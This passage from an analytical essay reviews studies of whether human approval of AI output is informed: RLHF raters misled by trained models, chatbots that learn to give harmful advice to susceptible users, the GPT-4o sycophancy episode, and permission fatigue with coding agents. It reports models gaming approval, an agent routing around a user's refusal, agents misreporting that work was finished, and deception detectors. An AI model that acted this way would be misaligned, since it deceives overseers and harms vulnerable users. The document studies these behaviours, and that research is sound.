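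The raters didn't know what they were approving, but it is less clear whether they could have found out. The passages contained the correct answers, which untimed readers had found, but three minutes was often too short to find them. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since the timed readers used their full three minutes on both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Under Moore's conditions, these raters would count as mistaken but not negligent, and the person who set the time limit would be partly responsible.

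Wen and colleagues also examined how the trained models persuaded people. On the reading task, the models invented more convincing evidence, quoted the passage selectively and argued consistently, whereas the earlier version had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read, and some of their faulty programs passed every test that the evaluators thought of. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

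The models were small, so the percentages are unlikely to be the same for today's models. The rates from before the models were trained on human approval may hold up better. At that stage, people with relevant experience, time to think and money at stake approved between 30% and 47% of the models' incorrect work.

### Models that learn whom to mislead

The model in Wen and colleagues' study had no information about its raters, but chatbot users often reveal a good deal about themselves. Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to take advantage of this, using other language models as simulated users who gave the chatbot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one set of conversations, users treated the chatbot as a therapist and wanted to do something harmful, such as return to using a drug. In one version of the experiment, only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging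 them. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice.

The background notes on the susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also targeted them when the researchers left this hint out. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

Because the users were simulated, the experiment gives no evidence about what real people know or would decide. It does show how an average can hide a strong influence on a few users. Suppose that 60 users in 100 approve of a chatbot's advice whatever it says, and that 2 more approve only because it manipulates them. The probability of necessity is 2/62, or about 3%, across all 62 approvals, but 100% for the 2 manipulated users. A developer who compared two large groups of users would see approval rise by only 2 percentage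 points, and on Feinberg's approach would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had barely influenced anyone.

Paid raters are probably safer from this kind of targeting. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge its output, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general.

### Buyers who found out afterwards

Telling people the truth and asking them again can show whether they would have decided otherwise. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with 200 participants in a simulated shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see the products' features and had to ask a chatbot about them. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and participants rated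 the chatbot again.

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored 3.74 at first and 2.65 afterwards, and 64% of its buyers returned the product when the researchers gave them the chance. A second chatbot, trained on ratings that took simulated outcomes into account, scored 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterwards, and 23% of its buyers returned the product.

These participants did not know what they were approving and could not have found out during the experiment, and most would have decided differently had they known. Their first ratings were sincere but almost useless for telling the two chatbots apart (3.74 and 3.69). A developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to suspect the chatbot that was misleading people about televisions.

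A language model playing the shopper gave the training ratings in this study, so only the final test involved people. Giving the truth to raters in a training programme is also harder than giving it to shoppers, because the consequences of advice may take months to appear. Liang and colleagues address this by simulating the consequences and showing them to the rater.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

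The best-known case outside the laboratory is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward, and the updated model flattered people and fuelled their anger.

According to OpenAI's own account, published on 2 May 2025, the company ran its usual automated evaluations before releasing the update, with generally good results, and gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured flattery. It chose to rely on the users' ratings over the testers' impressions. Within two days of completing the release, it was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage.

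Probably millions of clicks went into that reward signal, and as far as anyone knows, users gave them freely. A person who clicked the thumbs-up knew that they had liked the reply, but probably few realized that they were helping to decide how the model would talk to everybody, including people in a crisis. A user can also hardly report in a click how they will feel about the reply next month. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of the chatbot changes over time.

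No single click was a but-for cause, since the model would have turned out the same without it. The clicks affected the model only in aggregate, through the weight the company gave them. OpenAI published nothing on how many users would have clicked differently if they had known more.

The decision to launch was also a human approval of AI output, and there is more evidence about it. The company knew that its testers had doubts and could have looked further. Its trial with users could not have resolved those doubts, because it measured whether people liked the replies, and the update had been trained to produce replies that people liked. The company has said that the launch was the wrong call. Under Moore's conditions, this kind of negligence doesn't break the causal chain, so the company can be responsible for the launch while the model's flattery remains one of the launch's causes.

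### What raters go by

The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment lacked a fact, but raters who have all the facts may still base their approval on something else. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators score answers from several anonymous chatbots over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. The evaluators often conflated separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on fluency, tidy structure and plausible-looking citations, and they let well-written mistakes through. Many of them apparently believed they were judging whether an answer was true when they were judging how it read. The study had no comparison group that saw the same answers without the polish, so it cannot show how many verdicts would have changed.

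Replacing human raters with AI judges does not remove this problem. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares the two on answers to research questions and reports that AI judges, like people, favoured answers with more diverse citations. The AI judges' preference was stronger, by 5 to 7.5 percentage points for four of them, although they could not open the cited works. Diverse citations may be a reasonable sign of a careful answer, but an agent can also learn to supply them whether or not the works support what it says.

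Even raters' own explanations are poor evidence of what they approved. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare 20 pairs of chatbot replies and pick the better one, which is the standard task for raters. Participants had to explain some of their choices, and in four of these trials per person, the page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants reported the swap in only 9% of these 200 trials. Of the 50 people, 39 reported no swaps, although nine of them described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. One participant had preferred an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. Shown the other reply, which confused Lucifer with a planet, this participant praised it as specific and accurate.

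The experiment bears on what raters know about their own choices, not on how often they choose wrongly, because the participants' original clicks were genuine. This makes it harder to apply Moore's condition about motives by asking operators why they pressed the button. If people will give reasons for a choice they never made, an operator who says "I thought the work was good enough" may be making that up without realizing it. But an operator might remember an unearned reward better than a rater remembers the seventh of twenty unfamiliar texts.

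The participants also agreed with these pairs' existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Almost anything could have tipped the decision in comparisons this close, so the claim that a rater would have decided otherwise is easy to satisfy and not very informative.

Errors of this kind are hard for developers to see. Wu trained reward models, the programs that learn to predict raters' choices, on data with some preferences reversed at random. Reversing 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy on a standard test by less than one percentage point.

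### Requests that people wave through

Software agents now ask for a different kind of approval, such as when a coding agent asks to run a command on a user's computer. Approval lets the action proceed and usually doesn't reward the agent, although some companies, including Cursor, turn acceptances into reward. The largest studies of whether people read what they approve are based on these requests.

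Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence about whether approvals are informed. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the experiment replaced one ordinary request on the screen with a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

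The testers could have found out what they were approving by reading the line they were shown, but most of them evidently didn't read it or didn't think about it. The study probably exaggerates the problem, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a disaster, and because Anthropic was arguing for replacing such requests with an automated check, which stopped 89% of the same commands. The decline over a session is harder to discount, unless the testers who reached fifty requests were simply hastier than the rest.

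Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of close attention in people who must click "approve" many times. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. It also describes a user who refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. Hart and Honoré would probably still count an approval given out of tiredness as free, though perhaps not if the agent had caused the tiredness by splitting its work into two hundred requests.

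Reading a request carefully does not always make the approval informed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. The paper explains that they often did so because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but the person who approves it is approving whatever the script contains, which the request does not show.

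In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven kinds of agent action, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The rate was 61% among developers who carefully checked the code that agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

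The same survey suggests that ignorance of the danger is not the main reason. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much and how long people had used agents. The figures are self-reported by volunteers and cannot show that hearing about incidents makes anyone careless, but they matter for Moore's conditions. A developer who has never heard of an agent doing damage is negligent at most. One who knows the risk and approves without looking comes closer to recklessness, which sometimes breaks the causal chain. In the same survey, 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, which means many of these developers have also had warning that agents' summaries can be misleading.

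### People who knew and said yes

In most of these studies, the person approving lacked a relevant fact or did not look at the request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, comes closer to the case of a person pressing a button at an AI's request. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. Each request described the action in plain language, including any amount of money or recipient.

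Participants who had to decide about every action approved 40.3% of the unnecessary ones. Of these 34 participants, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it read private messages, and 11 let it buy a $25 lounge pass. They knew what they were allowing, and nothing forced them. They also decided quickly, taking about 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or roughly 8 seconds each.

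It is less clear that the participants were wrong. Yan counted an action as excessive if the assigned task did not require it, and a participant may have thought that a lounge pass was a good idea. The same ambiguity would arise with a reward button. If an operator rewards work that falls short of the written standard, someone has to decide whether the operator ignored the standard or disagreed with it. The experiment does suggest that polite, accurate requests succeed quite often, and that training could reinforce bare requests for an unearned reward even if they succeeded less often.

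### Warnings, records and rules

If a lack of information affects people's decisions, informing them should change those decisions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Their 80 volunteers each used one of four displays and together made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. In one example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request itself is suspicious.

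| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

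If the four groups were comparable, at least 37 of the 66 unsafe approvals in the first group, or 56%, depended on what the short description left out. The description these volunteers saw was true, but the people who designed the display had decided how much to include. Approvals that depend on such omissions fall under the exception for mistakes.

Most of the improvement came from supplying more facts. Hossain and colleagues could not establish that arranging the same facts better made a difference. They estimated that it reduced approvals of unsafe requests by 7.9 percentage points, but the range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Some of the improvement may also reflect general wariness, because people approved slightly fewer harmless requests too. Volunteers still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests when all the facts were on the screen. Where the problem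 depended on a connection across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the plain log and 7 of 30 with the combined statement. Those volunteers had the facts available, so it would be hard to call a rater in the same position deceived.

A second group of Yan's participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, deciding whether the agent could take each one freely, had to ask first, or could never take it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent then asked, they approved 66.8% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 40.3% in the group without rules. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the rule-writers saw only the requests that their rules passed on to them, and some of them joined after random assignment had ended. Still, the higher approval rate is discouraging for anyone who hopes that writing down a standard will make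 operators keep to it.

The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that general warnings are no better, since developers who knew of incidents were not more careful. Developers who habitually inspected the line-by-line changes in a program were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review. Both findings are only correlations, but the second fits the results from Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers also did better when they had something specific to check.

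### Misleading as a product of training and as an aim

This evidence about raters does not show whether an agent was trying to mislead them. Wen and colleagues call what they found unintended, meaning that the developers did not intend it, and distinguish it from experiments in which researchers deliberately trained or instructed a model to deceive. A model may produce misleading work without representing the rater's false belief as a goal. In the programming task, for example, training rewarded passing the two simplest tests. A model could learn from this to write programs that handle simple cases, which happen to be the cases that hurried people check, without representing hurried people at all.

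Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had used this approach to spot faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them on a secret cue, and it scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%. On models that had learned to mislead through ordinary training, the detector did little better than guessing. Those models may have had no internal marker for deceit, or they may have had one that the detector missed, so the result is stronger evidence about the detector than about the models.

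The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained look more purposeful because they treated susceptible users differently from everyone else, though a model can learn to respond to a cue in the conversation as mechanically as it learns anything else. The researchers also let one of these models write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, quite often expressed a willingness to deceive the user for that purpose, and only rarely stated a plainly harmful motive. Some of the reasoning misread the user's background to reach the rewarded conclusion. Williams and colleagues regard such reasoning as weak evidence of intent, because what a model writes before answering may not be what produces the answer.

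In one attempted remedy, another AI filtered out training examples in which the chatbot lied about a booking, and the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking at all. This resembles an agent finding another way to its goal when the first is blocked, except that the chatbot learned the new method through further training. To show that the model itself was looking for another way, a researcher would have to block its usual method within a single task and see whether it came up with one that training had never rewarded.

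Such a test could vary what the rater can check. Suppose an agent that leaves out failed tests learns that today's rater will open the test log but not the security report. If it now reports the failed test and hides a security fault, and adapts in the same way to other blind spots that never came up in training, its behaviour depends on what the rater will come to believe. An agent that left out failed tests only out of habit would continue to do so. Guaranteeing approval, as in Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, would then check whether the agent hid the fault to get approval.

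To show from a model's internals that it knowingly misled a rater, a researcher would need to find where the model represents that its work is faulty, since otherwise it may only be mistaken, and where it represents what the rater will think. The researcher could then change the second representation while leaving the first alone. If the model starts to report the fault once it expects the rater to see through its summary, it had chosen its wording partly because of the false belief it expected the rater to form.
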